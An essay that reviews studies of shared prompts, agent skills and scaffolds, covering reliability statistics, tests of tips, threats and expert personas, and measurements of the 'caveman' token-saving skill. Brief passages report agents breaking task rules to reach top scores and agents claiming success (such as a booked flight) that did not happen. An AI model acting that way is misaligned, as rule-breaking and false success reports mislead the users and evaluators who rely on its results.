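# What Word-of-Mouth Adoption of Prompts, Skills and Agent Scaffolds Rewards

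## How agent configurations are shared, and what users can learn by trying them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Given a task, it calls a tool (to read a file or run a command, for example), takes in the result, and repeats this until it reports that the task is finished. Programmers adopted these agents quickly. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 22 to 29% of 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, showed traces of a coding agent by February 2026.

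Many users add their own or someone else's instructions and programs to an agent. These additions are called configurations, a general term for anything a user adds around a model to change how it works.

The simplest configuration is a prompt, the text a user gives the model with a request. People share prompts as a phrase or paragraph to paste in before the question. A rules file stores such text permanently in a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent reads when it starts work in a project. It typically explains how to build and test the project and which conventions to follow. In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) examined 2,853 projects that use coding agents and found that rules files, which they call "context files", were the most common kind of configuration and often the only one.

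A skill is a shareable folder with an instruction file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts or reference documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December (*Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, 2025). Skills differ from rules files in when the agent reads them. According to *What are Agent Skills?*, the format's own introduction, an agent loads only each skill's name and description at startup. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running any scripts as needed. For example, one of Anthropic's own skills, for building elaborate web pages, has a description that reserves it for complex pages, followed by five steps that end with an optional test of the page. The model alone decides whether a task matches a skill. Destefanis, Graziotin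 and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, point out that unclear instructions can then lead to incomplete or incorrect work without any error message.

A plugin packages several additions, such as skills and scripts that run at set moments, so that a user can install them together. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds, and users also write and share their own. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. A change of scaffold can therefore alter the results even when the model stays the same.

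### From one user to the next

Skills have no central registry, and developers reuse them by copying folders from one project to another. Destefanis and colleagues collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories (published project folders) in July 2026, nine months after the format appeared. Of these files, 1,877,981 had distinct contents, and the other 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies. Seddik found in *Skill Constellations* (2026) that developers mostly copy whole catalogs in bulk, from sources that GitHub stars do not identify, so a copy does not necessarily reflect a considered choice.

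Marketplaces, public sites that list skills or plugins for installation, have grown up alongside the copying. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 47,645 records on claude-plugins.dev and 76,780 on ClawHub on 20 August 2026. Growth comes in bursts. *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) reports that another marketplace, skills.sh, went from 2,179 skills on 16 January 2026 to 40,285 on 5 February, with 8,857 added on 25 January alone. The next day, OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, gained 25,432 stars on GitHub, and Ling and colleagues suspect that one wave of public attention drove both increases. A later dump of skills.sh, used in *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026), holds 133,149 skills.

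With tens of thousands of instruction files to choose from, a newcomer goes by a colleague's recommendation, a demonstration on social media, or a popularity count, meaning a public number of stars, downloads, installs or votes. These counts are crude. A star takes one click, and the person who gives it need not have run anything. A download shows that somebody fetched the item, but not how well it worked. Sites also differ in what they count. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that skillsmp shows stars, ClawHub shows downloads, and both figures change daily. Stars also belong to repositories rather than individual skills. The 133,149 skills in the skills.sh dump sit in 13,460 repositories, so one star count covers about ten skills on average. Ling and colleagues found that 46.3% of the listings on skills.sh shared a name with at least one other, which splits installs and feedback among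 near-identical versions. A displayed count may also attract adopters by itself, regardless of merit.

### What shows at once and what takes many runs

Within minutes of installing a configuration, a user can see whether the output looks more polished or is longer, and whether the agent sets out a plan before it starts, which makes it seem methodical. The star count is visible even before installation. It takes many runs to learn how often the agent fails, how often it fails without anyone noticing, and how much the work costs. Some of this emerges only if the user looks for it.

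Unnoticed failures deserve the most attention because users report them as successes. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation, and a user who reads only that message will count a success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs over 50 programming tasks. One of the four models handed in work in every trial, so a user who judged it only by whether it delivered something would have rated it perfect, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its trials.

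Another weakness of demonstrations is that the person posting one chooses which run to show. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six agent-model pairings 52 times under fixed settings. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on the use of data, and those ten included the seven highest scores, so anyone who posted the best result would have posted a rule violation. The output of a run also reveals little about its cost. In the same experiments, one job cost a projected $0.08 per run at list prices through a scaffold called pi and $1.86 through Claude Code with the same model, mainly because of differences in how much repeated input the provider could serve from its cache.

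### Repeated success

The pass rate is the share of attempts that meet a task's fixed test of success. Reliability, a stricter notion, is how consistently a configuration succeeds over repeated attempts and varied tasks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then k attempts all succeed with probability p^k. Agents with pass rates of 90% and 99% are nearly indistinguishable on any one task, but the first completes ten tasks without a failure about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and the second about 90%.

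Evaluators write this measure as pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, and compare it with pass@k, the chance that at least one does. For a task with m recorded runs, c of them successful, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k from all m. This estimate is then averaged over tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, applied both measures to 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems graded by automated tests. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single try. Given five tries, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. If every task had the same 34.4% chance, five successes in a row would occur about 0.5% of the time. The observed 15.5% is higher because tasks differ, and the agent solves some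 of them nearly every time. A user whose work consists of such tasks can truthfully report that the configuration never fails.

Better models do not solve the problem by themselves. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but their measures of reliability rose only a little. They used a single scaffold on each benchmark, so other scaffolds might well show a different pattern. Rabanser and colleagues also observe that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works unattended.

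### Five tries each

Suppose one configuration succeeds 80% of the time and another 90%, so the worse one fails twice as often. A user tries each on five tasks and counts the successes correctly. How often will the comparison mislead the user?

The number of successes in five tries follows a binomial distribution. The better configuration gets all five right with probability 0.59 and the worse one with probability 0.33. The worse configuration scores higher about 17% of the time and ties about 34% of the time, so the user sees the better one come out ahead slightly less than half the time. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 200 runs of each configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

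A five-task trial will usually reveal a large difference. If the worse configuration had succeeded only 30% of the time, it would have matched or beaten the better one in about 3% of such trials. This fits Anthropic's remark that teams building agents get surprisingly far at first with manual testing and intuition. Users can rule out plainly broken configurations by trying them, but they cannot rank the rest this way.

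Measured comparisons roughly match the arithmetic. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time, and they estimate that settling the differences they observed would take roughly 39 to 113 runs per pairing. Jarmak found one configuration ahead of another by 0.054 points on a family of five tasks, with most of the lead coming from a single task. After three reruns of each configuration, the lead was 0.0035, and the two did not differ on that task. Results also varied across a whole benchmark when Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on all 500 tasks, with the same agent's pass rate varying by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs.

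In the flight-delay experiment, keeping the best rule-abiding result out of three attempts reliably improved what the agents delivered, even though three attempts were not enough to rank them. A user who reruns a task until they like the result will therefore get better results, and may credit the configuration for the improvement.

Word of mouth can still work, because it pools the experience of many people. If a hundred users each made the five-task comparison above and backed whichever configuration did better, on average 49 would back the better one, 17 would back the worse one, and 34 would have no preference, so the better configuration would almost always win the vote. Pooling averages out the noise in individual trials, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If all the users take the agent's own report of success at face value, or prefer the prettier output, a larger crowd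 only makes the wrong verdict firmer. The calculation also assumes that every user tries both configurations and votes independently, which isn't true of people who star a repository after watching a video.

### How much a weak signal is worth

A simple model shows how closely popularity has to track quality to be a useful guide. Let Q be a configuration's true quality and S its visible signal, such as its star count, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Star counts are so skewed that one would take logarithms or ranks before scaling them. If Q and S are jointly normal with correlation r, a configuration with signal s has expected quality r × s.

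An adopter who takes only configurations from the top fraction α by signal is choosing everything above some threshold c. The average signal among those is φ(c)/α, where φ is the height of the normal curve. This quantity is the selection intensity, a term from animal and plant breeding. The expected quality of the chosen group follows directly:

expected quality = r × selection intensity

For the top 1%, the cutoff c is 2.33 and the selection intensity is about 2.67. If the correlation between the signal and quality is only 0.2, the chosen configurations are on average about 0.5 standard deviations better than the pool, compared with 2.67 for a perfect signal. Selecting the top 10% instead lowers the intensity to about 1.75 and the improvement to 0.35 standard deviations.

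A weak signal thus still helps modestly on average, although under these assumptions roughly three in ten of the top 1% are worse than the average configuration. If pass rates in the pool have a standard deviation of three percentage points, choosing from the top 1% gains about 1.6 points on average over the average configuration, far too little for any single adopter to notice. Users can also add nothing, and that may be the better choice. If the average configuration lowers the pass rate by two points, those in the top 1% still lower it by 0.4 points on average.

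Selection does harm within the pool only if r is negative. Popularity can be modeled as a × V + b × Q + noise, where V is visible appeal, Q is quality, and a and b measure how strongly adopters respond to each. If V and Q have correlation ρ, the covariance of popularity with quality is aρ + b. With a and b positive, this is negative only when ρ is less than −b/a. Appeal that is unrelated to quality therefore weakens the signal without reversing it. The signal reverses only if appeal comes sufficiently at the expense of reliability: if adopters respond three times as strongly to appeal as to quality, ρ must be below −1/3. This could happen with an instruction to sound confident and leave out warnings, which would make an agent more pleasant to read and its failures harder to catch. Whether popular configurations are like this needs to be tested, as does the assumption that the correlation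 is constant. That assumption may well fail at the very top of the charts, where an author's fame could matter more than the contents of the file.

There are therefore two competing hypotheses. On the reliability hypothesis, users notice enough failures and successes for popularity to carry some information, so r is positive and widely adopted configurations tend to make agents succeed more often. On the appearance hypothesis, users adopt configurations for qualities they can see immediately. Popular configurations then look impressive and appear to succeed, but r is near zero, or negative if the impressive features interfere with the work. A direct test would measure the performance of many configurations, both popular and obscure, and correlate the results with their adoption counts. Studies more often compare one famous configuration with no configuration, which shows whether it helps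 but leaves r undetermined.

### What a fair comparison needs

The basic way to test a configuration is a paired test, which runs the same tasks with and without it, keeps everything else unchanged, and compares the results task by task. The runs without the configuration, on the same model and scaffold, are the baseline. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) is a good example. For every requirement, it starts two copies of the same software environment and gives the agent the same assignment in both, with the skill loaded in only one. Using the same tasks ensures that neither side does better by drawing easier ones. The result applies to the model and scaffold tested and may not carry over to others.

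Success has to be measured by a fixed check of the outcome, such as a suite of software tests. Where no such check exists, researchers often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Anthropic advises calibrating these judges against human experts. A judge that favors polished output, as users do, would not give an independent measure of success.

The usual test for pass-or-fail results is McNemar's test, which *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) applies to scaffolds and *The Regression Tax* (2026) to skills. It ignores tasks that pass both times or fail both times, and counts gains (tasks that failed without the scaffold or skill but passed with it) and regressions (the reverse). It then calculates how often a fair coin would split those tasks at least as unevenly. A coin would do so about 8% of the time for twelve gains and four regressions, so that result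 is not a clear win.

Individual flips between success and failure are easy to over-interpret. Zhang (2026) calculates in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* that if a skill has no effect and each run succeeds half the time, a single run per condition will show a regression on a quarter of tasks and a gain on another quarter. With three runs per condition, the skill will still appear to harm about 34% of tasks. Repeated runs are nevertheless necessary, because a test that runs each condition once, as *The Regression Tax* does, cannot estimate the variation between runs. Null results also need careful interpretation, since *SWE-Skills-Bench* classes a skill as ineffective whenever ten requirements fail to show a significant effect, and that label also covers skills whose effect was too small to detect with ten requirements.

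Zhang identifies a less obvious problem with counting only the runs in which the agent loaded the skill. If the skill is again useless and the success rate is 50%, the agent might happen to load the skill in exactly the runs that succeed. Those runs would show 100% success against 50% for independent baseline runs, so the skill would appear to add 50 points while having no effect. Studies have to count all tasks, including those where the agent didn't load the skill, because even an unused skill's description in the prompt can change what the agent does.

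Finally, a skill that makes the agent work longer changes both the information the agent has and the amount of computation it uses. Someone deciding whether to install the skill can evaluate it and its extra cost together, provided the study reports that cost. Showing that the skill makes better use of the same money requires a baseline agent with the same spending limit, which can spend any remaining money on more steps or a second attempt.

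## Tips, threats and expert roles: the prompt advice that spread first

Early ChatGPT users could change little except the text of their requests, so they shared phrases before they shared skills and rules files. The collection Awesome ChatGPT Prompts appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. According to prompts.chat, the project's website, it began as one user's way to organize prompts before ChatGPT had a history feature. The repository now has more than 142,000 stars. An e-book that grew out of it in early 2023 taught what prompts.chat calls the "Act As" technique, in which the user tells the model to act as a particular expert or character. Researchers call this a role or persona prompt.

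Later collections borrowed from earlier ones. BoredHumans, a collection of 964 prompts described in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025), drew on Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, among other sources. Marketplaces followed. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) reports that PromptBase lists more than 310,000 prompts at $2.99 to $29.99 each and claims over 500,000 users, while AIPRM, a free community, claims over two million. A sale shows only that the buyer expected a prompt to work. No known study compares the ratings or sales of marketplace prompts with their measured effect, so it is unclear whether bestsellers work better than other prompts.

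*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) credits the idea of offering a tip to a social media post suggesting that models respond better when the user promises money. Its experiments, which began on 1 December 2023, tried offers from $1 to $1,000. By the end of that month, another research paper had listed offering a tip as a numbered rule.

### Twenty-six rules

*Principled Instructions Are All You Need* (Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen, 2023) lists 26 rules for writing prompts. Many of them give the model useful information or structure, such as the intended audience, worked examples, or a complex task broken into steps. Others only add pressure or status. Rule 6 is to write "I'm going to tip $xxx for a better solution!", rule 10 is to include the words "You will be penalized", and rule 16 is to assign the model a role. Rule 1 is to leave out "please" and "thank you" if you want concise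 answers.

To test each rule, Bsharat and colleagues put 20 questions to each of seven models, once with the rule and once without, and had people compare the responses. For GPT-4 they reported average gains of 57.7% in quality and 36.4% in accuracy. The quality figure measures only how good the answers seemed to human readers. The accuracy figure comes from harder reasoning questions, but people scored those too, and some had no checkable answer. In one published example, which they count as an improvement in correctness, GPT-4 first rates the advice "If you have work, just start working" as helpful and then, after seeing three sample ratings, as not helpful.

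Some of the paired prompts also asked for different things. In an example about climate change, both versions request a short paragraph, but only the improved one asks for "differing viewpoints". A reader may prefer the second answer only because its prompt asked for more. Twenty questions per rule are too few to separate a useful rule from a useless one. Bsharat and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited selection of questions and that other assessors might judge differently.

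### "Please" against "I order you"

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) ran a far more thorough test in *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first in a series in which their Wharton School group checks common prompt advice. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two popular OpenAI models at the time, on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 100 times under each wording, which made 19,800 runs per model for each wording. One wording began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

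Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions each model got right in all 100 attempts, in at least 90, and in a majority. On GPT-4o, the two wordings did not differ significantly by any of these standards. On GPT-4o mini, "please" scored about six percentage points higher on the majority standard and made no significant difference on the stricter two.

On some individual questions, however, the same phrases made a large difference. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one phrase, and another question 63 points more often with the other. Even the tenth-largest gap in each direction was at least 22 points. With 100 attempts per wording, chance typically produces a gap of about seven points on a question the model gets right half the time, so chance cannot explain the largest gaps. Meincke and colleagues could not explain why a phrase helped on some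 questions and hurt on others. Across all 198 questions, the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

A phrase that helps on some tasks and hurts on others can collect sincere testimonials even if it has no average benefit. Suppose it raises the success rate from 20% to 80% on a tenth of all tasks, lowers it from 80% to 20% on another tenth, and does nothing elsewhere. A thousand users try it, each on one regular task. The phrase helps a hundred of them, and if each ran their task five times with it and five times without, about 97 would get more successes with it. More trials would correct a false impression due to luck, but here they would only make these users more confident, as long as they kept testing the same task. Another hundred users would find that the phrase ruins their results and delete it. If disappointed users mostly keep quiet, newcomers hear about a hundred successes and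 hardly any failures. Each testimonial is true for that user's task, but the phrase is as likely to hurt as to help a newcomer with a different one.

An instruction specifying the answer's format did more for reliability. When Meincke and colleagues removed it, the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. The share answered correctly in a majority of attempts did not change significantly, so a user who asked each question a few times might well have missed the loss. The researchers expect the effect of formatting to vary with the model and setting.

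Adding emotional language to a prompt also usually has little effect on accuracy. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed a sentence expressing happiness, fear, anger or another emotion before questions from six benchmarks. On three open models, most changes in accuracy were close to zero, and stronger wording added little. They then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, which produced more reliable gains than the average fixed emotion. The effects on individual questions are therefore partly predictable, but adding the same sentence to every question doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

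Small studies can also turn such variation into memorable advice. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) put 50 questions to GPT-4o in five tones and reported 84.8% accuracy for very rude prompts and 80.8% for very polite ones, a difference that amounts to two questions out of 50. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) reused the earlier study's polite and rude openings on 1,446 questions with three other models, ten times each. Where they found significant effects, rudeness lowered accuracy, and most of the effects disappeared when they pooled questions across subjects.

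The original pair then ran a larger test, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), with 570 questions, seven tones and ten runs per tone. This time the gap between the best and worst tone on GPT-4o was 1.2 points. A rude opening did best on that model and a very rude one on GPT-5-nano, but on two Gemini models the neutral opening came first and the rude one last. Cost varied more than accuracy. On Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the polite opening led to about 80% more billable output than the neutral one, with slightly lower accuracy. However, the neutral opening also asked for a single letter and the rude one forbade extra text, so tone may not be what changed the length.

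### Promises of money and threats of deletion

One of the seven openings was a threat that after a wrong answer "your environment will be wiped and permanently terminated". Compared with the neutral opening, it raised accuracy by 0.9 and 0.5 points on the two OpenAI models and lowered it by 1.6 and 1.2 points on the two Gemini models. Users of the two companies' models could therefore honestly give opposite advice about threats, based on differences too small to notice in ordinary use.

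Offers of money have been no more effective, even in tests of more recent models. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and solving small sudokus. Each model did each task 20 times under each prompt, and a program checked the answers. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised $0.50 per correct answer, 68.1% when it ruled out any payment, and 68.5% when it did not mention money. Individual models did better with the bonus on some tasks and worse on others, usually by no more than two answers in 20, about what chance would produce.

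Belotti and colleagues' explanation, that a model always works at maximum effort and so a promise can't increase it, goes too far, at least for writing. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translate from Chinese. Three model judges compared pairs of texts without seeing the prompts. The prompts promised that a sponsor would fund some cause if the text won a competition. Texts written for causes the model had ranked high in earlier choices won 51.2% of comparisons against texts for causes it had ranked low, which is no better than chance. But when the prompt simply stressed how important it was to do well, the text won 76.8% of the time.

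So urging a model to try harder does change what it writes, but how much better the result is remains less certain. The urged essays were on average 17 words longer and the incident reports 66 words longer, both used rarer words, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. Length probably does not account for all of the improvement, since a separate model also rated the essays' arguments as deeper and the translations as more fluent. These results do not measure whether the texts were accurate.

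A model's account of its own motivation is a poor guide to how well it will perform. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), prompts about money raised the motivation score that the small model Mistral 7B gave itself before a task from 81 to 85, and prompts about punishment raised it to 86. Its performance score fell by about 2% in both cases, so a user who judged the prompts by how eager the reply sounded would have kept one that made performance worse.

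### Expert roles

Role prompts have lasted better than tips. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) notes that guides frequently recommend them, and companies use them too. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode tells some models they are "the best coding agent on the planet", and that when Hermes detects a coding task, it adds an instruction to work like "a careful senior engineer".

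Giving a model a role can make it less accurate on questions with fixed answers. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested personas on six fairly small open models. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. But Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, cite several evaluations that found small and unpredictable effects on benchmark accuracy, including a later Prompting Science Report on expert personas.

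People usually assign a role to get an answer in the right tone and format for its audience, which these accuracy tests do not measure. Hu and colleagues' own results support this use of roles. Expert personas raised a model judge's scores for writing, role-play and extracting information, but lowered them for coding. When asked for an email seeking a supervisor's feedback on a report, a model with a writing persona added a subject line and listed the points for comment. The score rose from 7 to 9 out of 10, and most users would agree that the email was better.

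The benefit of an expert role depends on the request. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini and had another model grade the answers out of five. A simple expert role raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. The role's overall score was very slightly higher on requests for advice, but the plain prompt scored higher on requests for an explanation, 4.44 to 4.33. Zhou and Ackerman also found that the effect varied by task when they compared prompts such as "You are a world-class essayist" and "You are a skilled essayist". The grander title won 74.4% of the comparisons for essays but only 54.4% for translations, which is not distinguishable from an even split.

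Ji and colleagues' comparison is the most informative because its roles and tasks come from real conversations with chatbots. They ran each task on eight models with and without the role, and added requirements that a program could check, such as an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. Adding a role raised the score for expert depth on seven of the eight models, by 1 to 20 points out of 100, and the gains generally persisted when Ji and colleagues allowed for length. Three human graders broadly agreed with the model judge on this measure. Some of the added depth was substantial. For example, when a model was told to answer a question about predicting sepsis in patients with brain injuries "as a data scientist", its answer included a warning that the standard fluid treatment could be dangerous for them.

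On all eight models, however, the share of answers that met every checkable requirement fell by 17 to 30 points. This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues, who found that personas improved adherence to format. But their scores came from a model judge, whereas Ji and colleagues used fixed rules. The two studies may also have measured different things. Ji and colleagues found that roles did little harm to an answer's outer structure but made it much less likely to meet requirements about its content. The longer, more detailed answers also gave the models more room to make things up. The judge found unsupported specifics, most often statistics, in 7.3% of the largest Qwen model's responses with a role.

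These results fit the appearance hypothesis better than the results for tips and threats do. A reader sees the professional vocabulary and extra detail at once, but has to count sentences or look up a statistic to find the faults. With newer models, adding a role does not always increase expert depth. GPT-5.4 gained 8 points in expert depth with a role but lost 20 in meeting requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth, produced less complete work, and lost 17 points in meeting requirements.

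## The caveman skill: an advertised 65% saving, measured

The caveman skill, which appeared in April 2026, was promoted as a way to make answers cheaper, unlike tips, threats and expert roles, which were supposed to make them better. Its slogan was "why use many token when few token do trick". Most providers charge by the token, a word or part of a word, and caveman instructs an agent to use fewer of them. The agent drops articles, pleasantries and hedging but keeps code, commands and error messages exact.

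Julius Brussee, a developer in the Netherlands, created the repository on 4 April. It had 3,849 stars two days later (Ecosyste.ms' *caveman*, 2026), 24,900 on 14 April (Product Hunt's *Caveman*, 2026) and 64,800 in late May (GitHub Trending+'s *caveman*). By August, it had about 100,000.

The README's demonstrations pair a normal reply with a caveman one. Hackaday's *So Expensive, A Caveman Can Do It* (2026) reprinted one of these pairs on 6 April without testing the claim. In the normal reply, Claude suspects that some login code mishandles expiry times and offers to look. In the caveman reply, it names the faulty comparison and starts on a fix. The README labels the pair "Same fix. 75% less word", but only the caveman reply contains a fix. The normal reply reads like something the agent would write before looking at the code.

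### Ten questions and no agent

The first README advertised a saving of about 75% but had no benchmark. When people questioned the figure in *Caveman*, a Hacker News thread posted by tosh, Brussee replied that the skill was "very much intended to be a joke". Brussee wrote that the 75% came from preliminary testing and that the README should be more precise until proper benchmarks existed.

The 65% came from a benchmark that the project added soon afterwards. According to pantheon-org's *juliusbrussee-caveman* (2026), an outside review of the code, a script sends ten fixed programming questions straight to a Claude model, three times each with the skill and three times without, and takes the median length of the answers. The model has no files to read or tools to call. The script doesn't check whether the answers are right, and in April the project had not published the raw results.

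The savings ranged from 22% for rewriting a function to 87% for explaining a bug in a web page, with an average of 65%. Total tokens fell by 76%, from an average of 1,214 per answer without the skill to 294 with it. This figure is higher than 65% because some of the longest answers shrank most. In late May the README still advertised both 65% and 75%.

A large saving is plausible for chat. Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, adapted the style for questions about stored data and reported 64% fewer response tokens. In one example, the reply shrank from 208 tokens to 52, and the database query in it didn't change. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested a similar terse style on five sets of short questions. The style cut the cost of answers by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 on three of four commercial models. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose billed output is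 mostly hidden reasoning that the instruction doesn't shorten. The comparison prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in full sentences, which somewhat inflates these savings. Applying the style to the user's question lowered accuracy, and it raised the cost on three of the four models because they gave longer answers.

Users can also get shorter answers just by asking for them. The project's own page from November 2026, Caveman, gives output totals for ten questions to Claude Opus 5.5: 6,983 tokens with no instruction, 4,334 with "Answer concisely." and 4,119 with the skill. The two-word instruction achieved more than nine-tenths of the skill's saving. The skill saved about 22 more output tokens per question, but its rules take up about 1,160 tokens of input. Output tokens typically cost four to eight times as much as input tokens, according to Adeyemi and colleagues, so those 22 are worth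 at most about 170 input tokens, and typing "Answer concisely." is cheaper for a single question.

The skill may have had a larger advantage over the two words at first. In April, pantheon-org estimated that caveman answers were about half as long as concise ones, based on one run per question on an older model.

### The first test on coding tasks

*I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks* (Cavaglione, 2026) reports a paired test run when the skill had about 40,000 stars. The tasks were 101 real software problems from SWE-bench Pro, chosen at a difficulty where an agent might either succeed or fail. Claude Code, running Haiku 4.5, attempted each task twice, once as usual and once with the caveman instructions added to its system prompt. Faults in the benchmark spoiled nine tasks, leaving 92 pairs.

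With the caveman skill, average output fell 14%, from 15,300 to 13,200 tokens per task, and total cost fell 12%, from $38.06 to $33.66. The agent used more tokens with the skill on about a third of the tasks. The pass rate was 90.2% with the skill and 93.5% at baseline.

The saving was small because a coding agent writes little prose. Cavaglione went through the session records and found that 13.3% of the baseline output was narrative text. The rest was code, file paths and tool calls, which the skill leaves alone. The most it can save directly is therefore the share of prose multiplied by the fraction of that prose it removes:

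saving = share of prose × reduction in prose

If the skill removes 65% of the prose, a chat answer that is 90% prose shrinks by 59%, while an agent's output that is 13.3% prose shrinks by 8.6%. Removing all of the agent's prose would save only 13.3%.

The measured 14% is slightly above that ceiling. Cavaglione concludes that caveman was doing about as well as it could, but the same figures suggest that less than half of the saving came from shorter prose. With the skill, prose made up 9.5% of the output. Applied to the average task, the shares with and without the skill mean that prose fell from about 2,030 tokens to 1,250. That 38% reduction accounts for only five of the 14 points, and the other nine came from code and tool calls. The agent took an average of 39 turns per task instead of 42, so it did slightly less work. With one run per condition, the test can't establish whether the skill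 caused that or it was chance.

The same uncertainty applies to the most striking result, a task on which caveman doubled the output. Both versions solved it, but the caveman agent made 69 tool calls to the baseline's 24 and edited a second file that needed no change. The caveman agents took fewer turns on average, which counts against Cavaglione's view that this task shows a general pattern, where a model told to be terse offsets its savings by exploring more. Of the 79 tasks that both versions solved, only three ended in identical patches. Without a second baseline run, nobody knows how many patches would match between two runs without caveman.

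### A 29.5% saving that disappeared

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, published the second paired test in July 2026 as *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* It ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 on 86 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that uses automated tests to score each task from 0 to 1. JetBrains added one line of instructions that kept the skill on throughout.

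Over 82 usable pairs, output fell from 592,000 tokens to 542,000, or 8.5%. The formula above gives 8.6%, but the match may be luck because the prose share used in it comes from a different model and benchmark. JetBrains calls 8.5% a ceiling because the test forced the skill on, while users normally have to switch it on themselves. Some installations do work that way, but by late May the Claude Code version started automatically in every session, so for those users the test is close to ordinary use.

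JetBrains' first trial, of ten tasks run once each, exaggerated both how many tokens the skill saved and how much it hurt results. The skill appeared to save 29.5% in that trial, but 6.7% in a rerun of ten tasks with three attempts each. Its average score in the first trial was 0.25, against 0.38 for the baseline. The gap narrowed to 0.39 against 0.45 in the rerun, and to 0.31 against 0.33 in the full test.

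Ten tasks are too few because run length varies so much. If ten tasks are equally long and one run takes twice its usual length, the total rises by 10%, more than the entire effect the full test found. JetBrains advises never trusting a test with one run per task, but its own headline figure comes from such a test, which relied on its larger number of tasks to average out the variation.

Costs were even less stable. In the full test, the caveman runs cost $40.60 and the baseline runs $36.39, so the skill seemed to make the work 11.6% more expensive. One task caused the increase. With the skill, it grew past the length at which a higher price applies and cost $8.29, against $0.33 without. Excluding that task, the caveman runs were about 10% cheaper. The same task had produced an expensive baseline run in an earlier trial, so the skill probably didn't cause the high cost. A user comparing monthly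 bills could easily see a saving, an increase or no change.

### Did it make agents fail more often?

Neither test found a statistically significant drop in performance. In Cavaglione's test, seven tasks succeeded only without the skill and four only with it, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 55% of the time. In JetBrains' test, the skill scored higher on 8 tasks, lower on 10 and the same on 64 (p = 0.82). Across both tests, caveman did better on 12 tasks and worse on 17, a difference that is also well within what chance would produce.

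The tests can't, however, rule out a modest loss. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in Cavaglione's pass rate runs from a loss of ten percentage points to a gain of four. Average scores were about a third, so many of JetBrains' 64 ties were probably tasks that both versions failed, and those can't show whether the skill does harm.

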